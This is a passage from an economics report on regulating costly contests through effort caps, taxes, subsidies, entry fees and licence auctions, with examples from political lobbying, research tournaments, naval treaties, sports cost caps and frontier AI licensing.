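The last column also shows how much influence money has, because without contributions the politician would always choose the weaker lobbyist's policy. A limit of 50 reduces that influence the most. The weaker lobbyist never wants to contribute more than 50, but the stronger one may need to contribute up to 60 to also overcome the politician's preference, so only the stronger one uses soft money. The limit therefore makes the contest more even, and both effort and outlay rise.

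A limit below 50 leads the weaker lobbyist to use soft money too. Pastine and Pastine show that the extra cost is proportionally greater for the lobbyist whom the politician favours, so the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning rises again. Under a complete ban on direct contributions, the stronger lobbyist wins as often as it would with no limit.

Pastine and Pastine prove that a binding limit never increases the influence of money. They also find that a moderate limit does better than a ban unless the ban would end contributions altogether, which can happen when the politician's preference is strong. If the preference in the example were worth 40, a limit of 10 would be enough to end contributions, because overcoming the preference would cost the stronger lobbyist 100, the full value of the decision, even if its rival gave nothing.

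The best limit also depends on how well soft money works. If the preference were worth 20, the limit that minimises influence would be 40 when a soft dollar is a third as effective as a direct one, and 50 when it is half as effective. Pastine and Pastine apply this reasoning to *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let companies and unions buy advertisements about candidates shortly before an election. The ruling made soft money more effective, so a limit that was right before it may now be too strict.

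Their 2009 paper finds a similar pattern when lobbyists pay fines for exceeding the limit instead of using soft money. Most politicians probably prefer one of two policies to the other, so a flexible cap on contributions is unlikely to leave spending exactly the same.

### A tax on every unit of effort

A uniform tax is a flexible cap with the limit set at zero, which is why the levy of 1 per unit considered earlier halved effort in the all-pay auction without changing outlay. With a tax of 25%, contestants still spend 37.5, of which 30 goes to effort and 7.5 to the treasury.

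*Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) identifies conditions under which taxes on companies that compete for political favours raise revenue without reducing the companies' profits. The tax in the example does this because each contestant saves as much on effort as it pays in tax. If the effort consists of contributions to a politician, the politician bears the tax by receiving 30 instead of 37.5.

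Glazer and Konrad also consider taxes on profits, whose effects depend particularly on whether companies can deduct what they spend on the contest. Suppose the treasury takes 25% of the prize and allows no deduction. The contestants then behave as though they valued the prize at 75 and 37.5. Total effort falls to 28.1 and the treasury collects 21.9 on average, but the stronger contestant's expected gain falls from 50 to 37.5. This tax reduces effort slightly more than the 25% tax on effort does and raises nearly three times as much, but the stronger contestant bears part of the burden.

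The tax on effort has the same effect in a lottery contest. Two contestants who each value the prize at 100 spend 25 each on effort without a tax and 20 each with a tax of 25%. Including the tax, each still pays 25. Each also still wins half the time, because the chance of winning depends only on a contestant's share of total effort, and both have cut back in the same proportion.

A flexible cap, however, can save contestants money in a lottery contest. Suppose the same two rivals face a limit of 20, and effort above it costs three times as much. When both are at 20, one more unit would cost either of them 3 but be worth only about 1.25, so neither goes over the limit. Each pays 20, while under the tax each would pay 25 for the same effort. Any surcharge above 25% would hold them at the limit, and nobody would have to pay it. A regulator who believes luck plays a large part can therefore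 get the effect of a rigid cap from a fairly mild penalty.

### Taxes and subsidies that differ between contestants

A tax on only one contestant changes the gap between the contestants, so its effect depends on who pays it. The table shows how a tax of 1 per unit affects the usual contestants in an all-pay auction.

| Who pays the tax | Total effort | Total outlay | Stronger contestant's chance of winning | Contestants' combined gain |
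|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 |
| Both | 18.75 | 37.5 | 75% | 50 |
| Stronger contestant only | 50 | 75 | 50% | 0 |
| Weaker contestant only | 15.6 | 18.75 | 87.5% | 75 |

Taxing only the stronger contestant makes the two rivals equal. The weaker one then competes all the time, total effort rises by a third, and total outlay doubles. A government that taxed the biggest spender to slow a race could therefore intensify it. Taxing only the weaker contestant does much more to reduce spending, because it drives that contestant out most of the time.

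In a lottery contest, a tax on either contestant lowers total effort. The total falls from 33.3 without a tax to 25 if only the stronger contestant is taxed, and to 20 if only the weaker one is. But taxing the stronger contestant raises total outlay, which includes the tax, from 33.3 to 37.5.

Subsidies to effort have the opposite effect of taxes. If the government pays a quarter of both contestants' costs in the all-pay auction, total effort rises from 37.5 to 50. The government pays 12.5 and the contestants still pay 37.5, so they are no better off. If it pays half of the weaker contestant's costs and nothing to the stronger one, both behave as though they valued the prize at 100, and total effort rises to 100. A programme meant to help a small company keep up with a large one could therefore greatly increase their combined spending on the contest. That may be welcome if the effort is useful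 research, but not if it is lobbying.

A government can also tax or subsidise the prize itself. *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction* (Mealem and Nitzan, 2012) considers an organizer who wants as much effort as possible and can change what winning is worth to each contestant. The taxes must cover the subsidies on average. In an all-pay auction, the organizer gets the most effort by making the prize worth the same to both contestants. If they value it at 100 and 50, the organizer taxes the stronger contestant 25 for winning, or gives the weaker one 25 for winning. Both then compete for 75, and total effort doubles from 37.5 to 75.

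In a lottery contest, Mealem and Nitzan find that the organizer should narrow the gap between what the prize is worth to each contestant, but not close it. Their equations imply that total effort is highest when the prize is worth about 83 to the stronger contestant and 70 to the weaker. This raises total effort from 33.3 to 38.0, compared with 37.5 under full equality. Leaving the stronger contestant ahead works slightly better because that contestant wins, and so pays the tax, more often. A tax of about 17 on the stronger contestant can therefore fund a subsidy of about 20 for the weaker one.

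To reduce effort, a designer can tax the weaker contestant for winning and use the revenue to reward the stronger one for winning. In the all-pay auction, a tax of 25 on the weaker contestant's win could fund a bonus of about 3.4 for the stronger contestant's win. Total effort would fall from 37.5 to 15.5, the stronger contestant would win 88% of the time, and the contestants' combined gain would rise from 50 to 78.

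In theory, this does better than every cap and uniform tax considered so far at reducing waste without giving the prize to the wrong contestant. But it would be hard to defend in public, because the government would be taxing the weaker contestant to reward the stronger one. It would also have to know which was which. If the weaker contestant were a new company that might one day overtake the leader, the long-term loss could easily exceed the saving.

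Open taxes on a named rival may be rare, but ordinary contracts can have the same effect. *Discrimination in Contests*, by Mealem and Nitzan, gives the example of a pension fund that divides its portfolio between a well-known investment house and an obscure one. The well-known house accepts a lower commission than the industry average and the obscure one gets a higher commission, which amounts to a tax on the first and a subsidy to the second. Mealem and Nitzan regard such differences in the prize as legally feasible, whereas rules that give one contestant's effort more weight may face legal barriers.

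### Taxing or capping political contributions

Contributions can also carry information, which the models so far leave out. *Should we tax or cap political contributions?* (Cotton, 2009) models a politician who can sell either policy favours or access. Selling favours brings in more money, but selling access leads to better policy because the groups that get a meeting can present hard evidence for their case.

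A limit on contributions makes the politician more likely to sell access, which can help voters. But it also distorts what the politician can learn from the contributions. For example, if one group would have given 60 and another 30, a limit of 20 could make them look equally keen. Cotton finds that this distortion tends to make policy worse.

A tax can also ensure that the politician sells access, and it doesn't distort the information. A representative voter in Cotton's model therefore always prefers the tax to either a limit or no reform. But the politician may prefer the limit, which might help explain why a legislature would choose a cap even when a tax would serve voters better.

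### When to choose a price and when a quantity

Taxes and penalties raise the cost of effort instead of limiting its amount as a rigid cap does. The choice depends partly on what the regulator knows. In both the all-pay auction and the lottery contest, a uniform tax of 25% cuts total effort by a fifth whatever the valuations are, if the judge has no favourite. The regulator doesn't need to know who is stronger or by how much, and the tax has no harmful range to avoid, unlike a rigid cap.

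But the regulator won't know how much effort remains after the tax. The table shows how total effort in an all-pay auction changes if the prize's value doubles for both contestants.

| Rule | Valuations of 100 and 50 | Valuations of 200 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5 | 75 |
| Tax of 25% | 30 | 60 |
| Effort above 20 costs three times as much | 28.5 | 43 |
| Rigid cap of 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Rigid cap of 15 | 30 | 30 |

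The tax and the cap of 15 look equally strict at first, but if the prize doubles in value, total effort doubles under the tax and stays at 30 under the cap. A rigid cap is therefore the better choice when effort becomes dangerous beyond a known level and the prize's value could rise quickly, provided the cap is low enough to keep effort below that level and people cannot exceed it.

If each additional unit of effort does about the same harm, a tax is usually better than a firm cap. Contestants who value the prize more can still put in more effort, so the prize still tends to go to the one who values it most. A flexible cap falls between the two and suits cases where very high efforts do most of the harm. In the first column, a tax of about 32% would also reduce total effort to 28.5, but it would allow efforts of up to 38, while the flexible cap stops them at 30.

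Setting the rate well still takes a lot of information. Moore (2023), in *Optimal Taxation with Political Externalities*, works out the best tax or subsidy on political donations for a government that thinks donors have too much influence. The best rate depends on how donors respond to the price of giving, how effective campaign spending is, and whether the tax makes donations more or less sensitive to what candidates promise.

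If the aim is to save the contestants money, a uniform tax without a rebate is the wrong tool in either model. A gradual penalty can work in a lottery contest, but in an all-pay auction with equal costs and an impartial judge, the regulator would need a low rigid cap.

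## Charging for entry or auctioning it

Unlike a tax on effort, an entry fee works mainly by keeping contestants out. It can reduce effort considerably, but in a contest between equals it saves the contestants nothing, because they pay in fees what they no longer spend on effort. If the organiser adds the fees to the prize, effort can even rise.

### How a fee limits effort

Suppose ten equal contestants could enter a lottery contest for a prize worth 100. If n of them enter, each puts in effort worth 100(n−1)/n², so total effort is 100(n−1)/n. Each has a 1/n chance of winning, so its expected profit is 100/n². More contestants enter as long as that profit covers the entry fee.

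| Fee | Entrants | Total effort | Fees paid | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 | 4 | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| 10 | 3 | 66.7 | 30 | 96.7 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Effort falls in steps as the fee rises. Any fee between 11.1 and 25 leaves two entrants, so raising it from 12 to 25 collects more money without reducing effort. Above 25, a second entrant would lose money, so if contestants can see who has already entered, only one will pay, and that contestant will win with almost no effort.

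Between unequal rivals, a much smaller fee can end the contest. With the usual valuations of 100 and 50, a fee of 6 is enough to keep the weaker contestant out of the lottery contest, and any fee at all keeps it out of the all-pay auction. The stronger contestant then wins the prize by paying only the fee. This resembles the tax on the weaker contestant discussed earlier, except that the government charges everyone the same and doesn't need to know who is weaker. Such a small fee is a good way to stop effort that is pure waste, but it works poorly if the effort was useful or the weaker contestant might have improved.

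### What students did when entry cost money

Contestants often have to commit before they know who else will compete. *Contests with entry fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2023) analyses a lottery contest in which equal players simultaneously decide whether to enter and how much to bid. With two players and a prize of 100, both enter at any fee up to 25. At higher fees, each enters with the probability p at which it breaks even on average. An entrant's expected profit before the fee is 100 − 75p, so at a fee of 40 each player enters 80% of the time. Total effort then averages 32, and total outlay, including fees, averages 96. The outlay is below 100 only because both players stay out 4% of the time, leaving the prize unclaimed.

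Duffy and his colleagues tested this with 120 students in California, 48 of them playing in pairs and 72 in groups of three. Each student faced each of six fees once and received enough points to pay the fee and still bid up to 120. The table shows the results for pairs, with total effort calculated from the average entry rates and bids.

| Fee | Entry rate, predicted | Entry rate, observed | Total effort, predicted | Total effort, observed | Total outlay, predicted | Total outlay, observed |
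|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% | 50 | 78 | 50 | 78 |
| 11 | 100% | 88% | 50 | 82 | 72 | 101 |
| 25 | 100% | 73% | 50 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 80% | 60% | 32 | 52 | 96 | 101 |
| 70 | 40% | 50% | 8 | 39 | 64 | 109 |
| 110 | 0% | 19% | 0 | 20 | 0 | 61 |

Higher fees reduced effort almost entirely by keeping people out. Among students who entered, the average bid stayed between 39 and 47 at every fee up to 70. But students bid far more than the theory predicts, and too many entered when the fee was high. Nearly a fifth paid 110 to compete for a prize of 100, which guaranteed a loss. With only one round at each fee, they had little chance to learn from such mistakes.

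In the groups of three, students paid 165 in total for a prize of 100 when the entry fee was 40, almost twice the predicted 87. They paid 102 when entry was free, so introducing the fee to save contestants money would have had the opposite effect.

In the experiment, a small fee mainly removed students who were putting in little effort anyway. When the fee rose from 0 to 11, the average bid in pairs went up slightly, partly because the students who now stayed out had bid only about 11 when entry was free. Students who described themselves as willing to take risks were more likely to enter, so a high fee may select for risk-taking as well as ability. Duffy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Anderson and Stafford, in which players entered before choosing their effort. An entry fee again reduced both participation and effort.

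### Research tournaments with few entrants

Sponsors of research may restrict entry because they want more from each entrant. They often can't write an ordinary contract for an invention, because the researcher's effort is hard to observe and a court couldn't verify the quality of the result. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor, 1995) analyses a tournament as the solution, in which the sponsor fixes a prize in advance and pays it to whoever produces the best innovation. Identical firms pay a fee to enter and then make a series of costly attempts of random quality, deciding after each one whether to try again.

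Taylor finds that free entry isn't the best rule, because each firm does less research when it has more rivals. For example, suppose a contest has no deadline, the prize is 100, each attempt costs 1, and every firm keeps trying until its result meets some standard. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting the standard, multiplied by the firm's expected share of the prize (100/n with n firms), is at least 1. With two firms, each tries until it gets a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 attempts on average. With four, the standard drops to the top 4%, which takes 25. The firms average 100 attempts in total either way, but the winning result is slightly better with two.

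The firms in this example spend the whole prize on research, so they have no profit left to pay a fee. A deadline would limit how many times they could try, which would leave them some profit that the sponsor could recover by charging for entry. According to Taylor, a well-designed tournament balances the risk that firms produce more quality than is worth its cost against the risk that they produce too little.

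In a dissertation, Korpeoglu (2015) disputes the case for restricting entry and argues that earlier work overlooked a way in which extra contestants increase effort. With more entrants, the runner-up is likely to perform better, so the winner has to do more to stay ahead. Korpeoglu concludes that open entry is the sponsor's best choice more often than earlier researchers claimed.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* for contests in which the highest effort wins and abilities are private. Their organiser can rank the applicants and admits only the ablest. Every contestant's effort is highest when the organiser admits everyone, even though contestants in a restricted contest know that their rivals are strong. A regulator who wants less effort can therefore exclude applicants without making the remaining ones try harder than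 they would in an open contest. But when the organiser already admits fewer than about half of the applicants, excluding one more can increase the effort of some who remain.

### Why two entrants are often enough

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, extend Taylor's approach to firms with different costs. Each unit of effort works like one random draw of an innovation, and the best draw wins. A firm's chance of winning is therefore its share of all the draws, which makes the tournament a lottery contest. Each firm also pays a fixed cost to take part.

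Suppose the sponsor wants 50 units of research in total, and each unit costs every firm 1. With two firms, the prize must be 100, and each firm will pay 25 to enter, so the sponsor's net cost is 50. With three firms, a prize of 75 is enough, but each firm will pay only 8.3, and the net cost is again 50. The fees recover all the firms' profits, so the sponsor pays only what the research costs. If each firm also has a fixed cost of 5, the sponsor pays that too, and its net cost is 60 with two firms and 65 with three.

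Admitting two firms instead of three has a larger advantage if the third is less efficient. Suppose the fixed cost is zero but the third firm's research costs 1.5 per unit. To get a total of 50 units from all three, the sponsor must offer a prize of 87.5, and the third firm will pay only 1.8 to enter. If everyone pays the same fee, the two better firms also pay 1.8 and keep most of their profits. The sponsor's net cost rises from 50 with two firms to 82 with three.

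Fullerton and McAfee (1996) prove in an appendix that having two entrants costs the sponsor least if the ratio of the weakest entrant's cost to the average cost does not fall as each firm is added. The condition fails when, for example, one firm has a cost of 1 and two others have a cost of 2. The sponsor then pays 117 with two firms but 110 with all three, because an efficient firm with a single weak rival has little reason to work hard.

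A sponsor who wants to get a fixed amount of research cheaply chooses two entrants and adjusts the prize. A regulator who wants less research might also choose two, because if the prize stays at 100, moving from three equal entrants to two cuts total effort from 66.7 to 50.

### Auctioning the places

To set a fee that admits the right firms, the sponsor needs to know roughly what each expects to earn. Auctioning a fixed number of places would avoid this problem if the ablest firms were willing to pay the most, but in Fullerton and McAfee's model they may not be.

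What a place is worth depends on who else gets one. Suppose the sponsor admits two firms, which both pay the highest losing bid. If the auction is going to select the two most efficient firms, each should bid what it would earn as the weaker of the two, because only then does its exact bid matter. Now suppose 10% of firms have a cost of 1 and the rest have costs spread evenly between 1.9 and 2. For a prize of 100, Fullerton and McAfee's formula gives these bids:

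- A firm with a cost of 1 would face an equal and bid 25.
- A firm with a cost of 1.9 could only be the weaker entrant if its rival had a cost of 1, so it would bid 12.
- A firm with a cost of 2 would probably face a rival almost as inefficient as itself, so it would bid 23.

The least efficient firms would outbid more efficient ones, so this auction can't reliably choose the best two. Fullerton and McAfee show that the outcome depends on how costs are distributed. In some industries bids fall steadily as costs rise, but a sponsor who knows little about the firms can't be sure their bids will follow that pattern.

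Fullerton and McAfee fix the auction by making every bidder pay its bid, including those who don't win a place. In this all-pay auction, a firm raises its bid until the extra chance of a place no longer justifies the certain extra payment. A slightly more efficient firm gains at least as much from a place, so it is willing to bid slightly more. Bids therefore always rise with efficiency, provided that a place is worth something to every firm that might get the last one. A place may be worth nothing to a weak firm that expects to face two much stronger ones, so Fullerton and McAfee add a small interim prize for everyone who wins a place.

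The drawback is that selection becomes a contest of its own, and the losers get nothing back. Cash bids at least go to the sponsor. *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction* (Giebe, 2010) compares entry auctions to shortlisting, where firms may instead have to write detailed proposals or build prototypes. That work uses real resources, and a regulator trying to reduce waste would have to count it.

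*Innovation contests with entry auction* (Giebe, 2014) finds that ordinary auctions can work if ability gives a firm a head start, equivalent to a number of free attempts, rather than making each attempt cheaper. With a prize of 100, two entrants and a cost of 1 per attempt, each firm wants 25 attempts in total. A firm with a head start of 10 pays for 15, while one with a head start of 4 pays for 21. Each wins half the time, so their expected profits before any fixed cost are 35 and 29, whoever their rival is.

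Because these profits depend only on a firm's own ability, each firm can bid what a place is worth to it. If four firms have head starts of 10, 8, 4 and 2, they bid 35, 33, 29 and 27. The two highest bidders get places, and each pays 29, the third-highest bid. In this model, the best number of entrants can be more than two, because each new firm brings its own free attempts as well as its fixed cost. The sponsor still has to choose the number of places, but that requires less information than setting the right fee.

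### When the fees go into the prize

In many competitions, the organiser adds the entry fees to the prize. *Enhancing Effort Supply with Prize-Augmenting Entry Fees* (Hammond, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies such fees in an all-pay auction where contestants' abilities are private. A fee still discourages entry, but those who enter compete for a larger prize. The paper finds that the fee that maximises total effort is always above zero but finite.

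Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100. Each contestant's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit of effort costs 1 divided by ability, so a contestant with an ability of 0.5 pays 2 per unit. Each chooses how much effort to make without knowing whether the other has entered. The least able entrant makes no effort and wins only if its rival stays out.

If the organiser keeps a fee of 50, the weakest contestant who enters needs a 50% chance of being alone to break even, so only contestants with ability above 0.5 enter. If the organiser adds the fee to the prize, a lone entrant collects 150, and the chance of being alone needs to be only one in three. More contestants enter, and when both do, they compete for 200. If P is the prize with two entrants and t is the lowest ability at which contestants enter, an entrant with ability a puts in P(a² − t²)/2.

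| Fee | Chance that each enters, fee kept | Total effort, fee kept | Chance that each enters, fee added to prize | Total effort, fee added to prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33.3 | 100% | 33.3 |
| 25 | 75% | 28.1 | 80% | 44.8 |
| 50 | 50% | 16.7 | 67% | 49.4 |
| 75 | 25% | 5.2 | 57% | 50.5 |
| 150 | 0% | 0 | 40% | 46.9 |

A fee of 50 halves effort if the organiser keeps it and raises effort by almost half if it goes into the prize. When the fee goes into the prize, total effort peaks at a fee of about 77. At three times that fee, total effort falls to about 41, still more than with no fee.

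Hammond and his colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory with two-player contests. They set the fee at zero, at the level that should maximise total effort, or at three times that level. As predicted, the middle fee produced the most effort. Duffy and colleagues used groups of three and found that a fee of 40 raised the most revenue, whereas the theory had predicted 11. But in their experiment the fee did not go into the prize, and they measured revenue including fees, while Hammond and his colleagues measured effort.

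### A licence fee for frontier AI

A government could charge an entry fee for frontier AI by requiring companies to buy a licence to develop the most capable models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. His aim was to enforce safety standards, not to charge for entry. But any licence whose conditions cost every company about the same to meet would also work like an entry fee, except that nobody would receive the money.

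Such a fee would mostly affect small companies. Suppose two leading AI companies each value winning at 100, a smaller one values it at 60, and luck matters enough that a lottery contest describes the race. The leaders put in 24.8 each and the smaller company 5.0, for a total of 54.5. The smaller company expects to gain only 0.5, so a fee of 1 keeps it out. The leaders then put in 25 each, for a total of 50.

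Total effort falls by 8%, but the leaders don't slow down. Each leader's expected gain rises from 20.7 to 24 after the licence fee of 1. Established companies might therefore support a licence fee for reasons unrelated to safety. These figures don't show whether fewer developers would also race less dangerously.

An entry fee would have to be enormous to push out one of the leaders. If three equal companies each valued winning at $900 billion, each would expect a profit of $100 billion, and only a fee above that would make one leave. A fee of $100 million could easily stop a start-up, but if Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all paid it, the total would be less than 0.1% of their forecast capital spending for 2026.

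A fixed fee would also lose its effect as AI became more valuable. With a fee of 10 and a prize of 100, three equal companies enter. If the prize doubles, a fourth joins and total effort rises from 66.7 to 150. *Optimal Price of Entry into a Competition* (2021) finds that when the prize becomes more valuable, a profit-maximising organiser raises the entry price enough to keep entry unchanged. A regulator would have to do the same, which could be difficult if the fee were written into law.

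Auctioning a few licences would at least fix the number of developers. Whether it selected the most capable ones would depend on the source of their advantage. Cheaper computing resembles the lower costs in Fullerton and McAfee's model, where ordinary auctions can fail to select the best entrants, while accumulated know-how is closer to the head start in Giebe's model. Neither model includes safety. A company that planned to spend less on safety could expect higher profits and afford to bid more, so a government would need to check each company's safety before letting it bid.

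The revenue could also intensify the race if the government used it to buy services from whichever company had the best model. This would add the licence fees to the prize, giving licensed companies more reason to race. A fee for each large training run would avoid the main weakness of a one-off licence, because companies that trained more would pay more. However, it would work more like a tax on effort than an entry fee.

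## Closing the ways round a limit

Contestants usually have several ways to try to win. A company that wants a government contract can improve its product, lobby officials or bribe them, and a regulator who caps one of these may find that the company spends more on the others. How much more depends mainly on how easily one method can replace another. Capping one method can save a lot of money if each needs the other to be useful, but a very tight cap may save nothing if one can stand in for the other.

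### Inputs that need each other

In *Multi-activity contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008) study a lottery contest in which two rivals each choose how much to put into several activities. A contestant's effort is the product of these inputs, each raised to a power (the Cobb-Douglas form). A contestant who puts nothing into one of the activities has no chance of winning, so the inputs are complements.

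Suppose two equal contestants compete for a prize of 100. Each spends x on research and y on lobbying, and its effort is √x × √y. In equilibrium, each wins half the time, and one more unit of research raises a contestant's chance of winning by 1/(8x), which is worth 12.5/x. Contestants add research until this gain equals the cost of 1, so x = 12.5. The same reasoning gives y = 12.5, so each contestant spends 25 and the total is 50.

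Now suppose a regulator caps lobbying at 5. Both contestants lobby up to the cap, so lobbying multiplies their efforts by the same factor, which cancels out of their shares. One more unit of research is still worth 12.5/x, so each still spends 12.5 on research. Total spending falls from 50 to 35.

Both contestants are better off under this cap, but each would like to break it. At the cap, one more unit of lobbying would cost 1 and be worth 2.5. If the cap were 1, an extra unit would be worth 12.5. Arbatskaya and Mialon conclude that rivals often can't keep an agreement to restrain themselves even when it would benefit them both, and that the temptation to break it is strongest when the cap is tight and the prize is large.

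When rivals are unequal, capping one input can change spending on the other. Suppose two companies, A and B, are equally good at research, but A can lobby at a quarter of B's cost. Without a cap, A wins two thirds of the time and each company spends 11.1 on research. A cap that almost eliminates lobbying makes the contest even, and each company then spends 12.5 on research. A would probably oppose the cap, because its expected gain would fall from 44.4 to 37.5.

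The effect reverses if lobbying was keeping the contest close. Suppose A's research costs a quarter of B's, but B's lobbying costs a quarter of A's. The two advantages cancel out, and each company spends 12.5 on research. Without lobbying, A becomes the clear favourite and each company's research spending falls to 11.1. A government that wants more research might therefore do better to tolerate some wasteful lobbying.

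Like Che and Gale's rigid cap, a limit that makes rivals more equal can raise total spending, but here this happens only if the rivals start out extremely unequal. In the example where only lobbying costs differ, A's cost would have to be less than about a thirty-fourth of B's.

### Inputs that replace each other

Now suppose the two equal contestants can use a second input that is a perfect substitute for the first but half as effective. If a contestant spends x on the first input and y on the second, its effort is x + y/2.

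When both contestants make an effort of e, one more unit of effort is worth 25/e to each of them. Without a cap, a unit costs 1 through the first input, so each contestant stops at e = 25. A contestant who has reached a cap of m must pay 2 for the next unit, because it has to use the substitute. That is worthwhile only if 25/e is more than 2, or in other words if e is below 12.5. There are two cases:

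- If m is between 12.5 and 25, nobody uses the substitute, and each contestant spends m.
- If m is below 12.5, each contestant uses the substitute to bring its effort up to 12.5. It spends m + 2(12.5 − m), which equals 25 − m.

The table compares this example with the earlier one, in which the inputs were complements. Its last row shows a ban for substitutes and a cap very close to zero for complements.

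| Cap on one input | Each contestant's spending, complements | Each contestant's spending, substitutes | Each contestant's effort, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Zero or almost zero | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |

When substitutes are available, a cap of 12.5 halves both spending and effort. Tightening the cap further doesn't reduce effort, and a ban raises spending back to 25, the same as without a limit, for half the effort.

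A tighter cap can work when the substitute is less effective. If the substitute were a tenth as effective as the first input, a cap of 2.5 would hold each contestant's spending at 2.5. A ban would still bring spending back to 25, because contestants would buy large amounts of the substitute. A regulator who knows only that the substitute is poor should therefore be wary of a complete ban.

Most real inputs probably fall between these extremes. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. It is 1 in Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, which is why research spending stays unchanged in the first example. If the regulator again caps one of two equally useful inputs at 5, each contestant's spending on the other input falls from 12.5 to 9.0 when the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to 16.0 when it is 2.

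Hausken (2016), in *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, objects that multiplying inputs becomes less realistic as their number grows, because contestants can often win without using all of them. A presidential campaign might do without negative advertising, for example. Hausken's model adds the inputs instead. If two inputs work in the same way, a contestant uses only the cheaper one, but if some have diminishing returns, contestants spread their money across several.

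Arbatskaya and Mialon find that an additional activity raises total spending between equally matched contestants. Hausken finds that it lowers spending, because contestants can use each activity where it works best. In one of his examples, the prize is 10 and contestants can use a main activity with constant returns or a side activity whose effect grows only with the square root of spending. With both available, each contestant spends 2.25. Banning the side activity raises this to 2.5, while banning the main one cuts it to 1.25. Contestants don't move all their spending to the side activity when the main one is banned, so a regulator who wants to reduce spending should restrict the main one.

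### Battleships and cruisers

Navies faced this problem after the First World War. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) contains the terms the five powers agreed in Washington in 1922. They limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (the largest warships apart from aircraft carriers) to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, they also agreed not to start building any more capital ships until November 1931.

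The negotiators anticipated several ways round these limits. A country that gave up a ship had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. It couldn't build an oversized warship for another country, or prepare merchant ships in peacetime to carry guns larger than 6 inches. But the treaty let a country build as many cruisers as it liked, as long as each displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches.

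According to *Treaty Cruiser*, the treaty curbed the battleship race but accidentally replaced it with a race to build cruisers that reached both limits. British shipyards completed 13 County-class cruisers, each with eight 8-inch guns. The Peace Economy Project, an advocacy group, reports that Japan had built or was building 12 heavy cruisers by the time the powers met in London in 1930. At that meeting, they limited heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan (Naval Gazing, 2019).

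The cruisers seem to have replaced only part of what the navies gave up. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, reports that American naval experts had wanted 820,000 tons of capital ships, 295,000 more than the treaty allowed. Eighteen cruisers of 10,000 tons each would total 180,000 tons. Tonnage is a crude measure of cost and fighting power, but the comparison suggests the treaty still limited the overall race.

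It is also hard to tell how many of these cruisers the navies would have built without the treaty. *Treaty Cruiser* notes that Britain's Hawkins class had already made the 8-inch gun standard for long-range cruisers. Fanning reports that before the treaty, American naval experts wanted twice as many cruisers as Japan. The treaty may not be the only reason for the pause in battleship building either, since all three major naval powers wanted to save money. Some substitution seems likely, but the treaty may have failed to stop the cruiser race rather than caused it.

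Closing the gap was difficult because the countries wanted different kinds of cruiser. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the United States wanted fewer, larger ships with 8-inch guns, while Britain wanted more, smaller ships with 6-inch guns. The talks deadlocked over this, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The American government then looked for a "yardstick" to compare the two kinds of ship, but never produced one.

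Other substitutes made a fair comparison even harder. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* explains that American officers didn't think equal navies would give the United States and Britain equal sea power. Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert to cruisers.

The London treaty of 1930 set separate limits rather than a single one. For example, it allowed Britain and the United States 150,000 tons of destroyers each, and no destroyer could exceed 1,850 tons. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* points out that the size limit stopped countries from building larger ships and calling them destroyers. But contestants can also adapt to more detailed rules. Naval Gazing traces American light cruisers such as the USS *Brooklyn* to the London treaty, which had just limited the number of heavy cruisers.

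### Cost caps in sport

Sports leagues have an easier task because they can measure most inputs in money. In 2021, Formula 1 began limiting each team's spending on its car. The limit started at $145 million and fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, before adjustments for inflation and extra races. A team that saved money on materials could spend it on designers, but couldn't exceed the total.

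The cap did not cover marketing, engines, or the pay of drivers and the three highest-paid staff members, so a rich team could still outbid its rivals for a driver or a chief designer. Whether the cap would make it want to bid more depends on how far a better driver can make up for a slower car.

Red Bull exceeded the limit in the first year by 1.6%, or by about 0.4% if it had treated a tax credit correctly. Formula 1's governing body fined the team $7 million and cut its aerodynamic testing by 10%. Red Bull still won 21 of the 22 races in 2023. Spending outside the cap might have helped, but new technical rules had taken effect in 2022, and Red Bull may have designed the best car for them. No one can tell from the results alone how much money the teams moved into the exempt categories.

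A rugby case provides more direct evidence of spending that bypassed a cap. England's top division limited what clubs could pay their players, but the owner of Saracens had invested in businesses with some of its players. The club argued that these investments weren't salary. In 2019, a disciplinary panel disagreed and found that Saracens had exceeded the cap by about £1.1 million in the 2016–17 season and £0.9 million in 2018–19. It fined the club about £5.4 million and deducted 35 league points.

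Saracens won the league in 2018 and 2019, but this doesn't prove that the extra money was the reason. Several of the club's best players had come through its own youth academy, so the investments may have helped keep a strong team together rather than create one.

### Choosing what to limit

A regulator could cap a contestant's total spending, cap the input hardest to replace, or cap the effort that the inputs produce. In the example with substitutes, a cap of 5 on the first input leaves each contestant spending 20. A cap of 5 on total spending reduces spending to 5. So does a cap of 5 on effort, because switching to the substitute would then achieve nothing.

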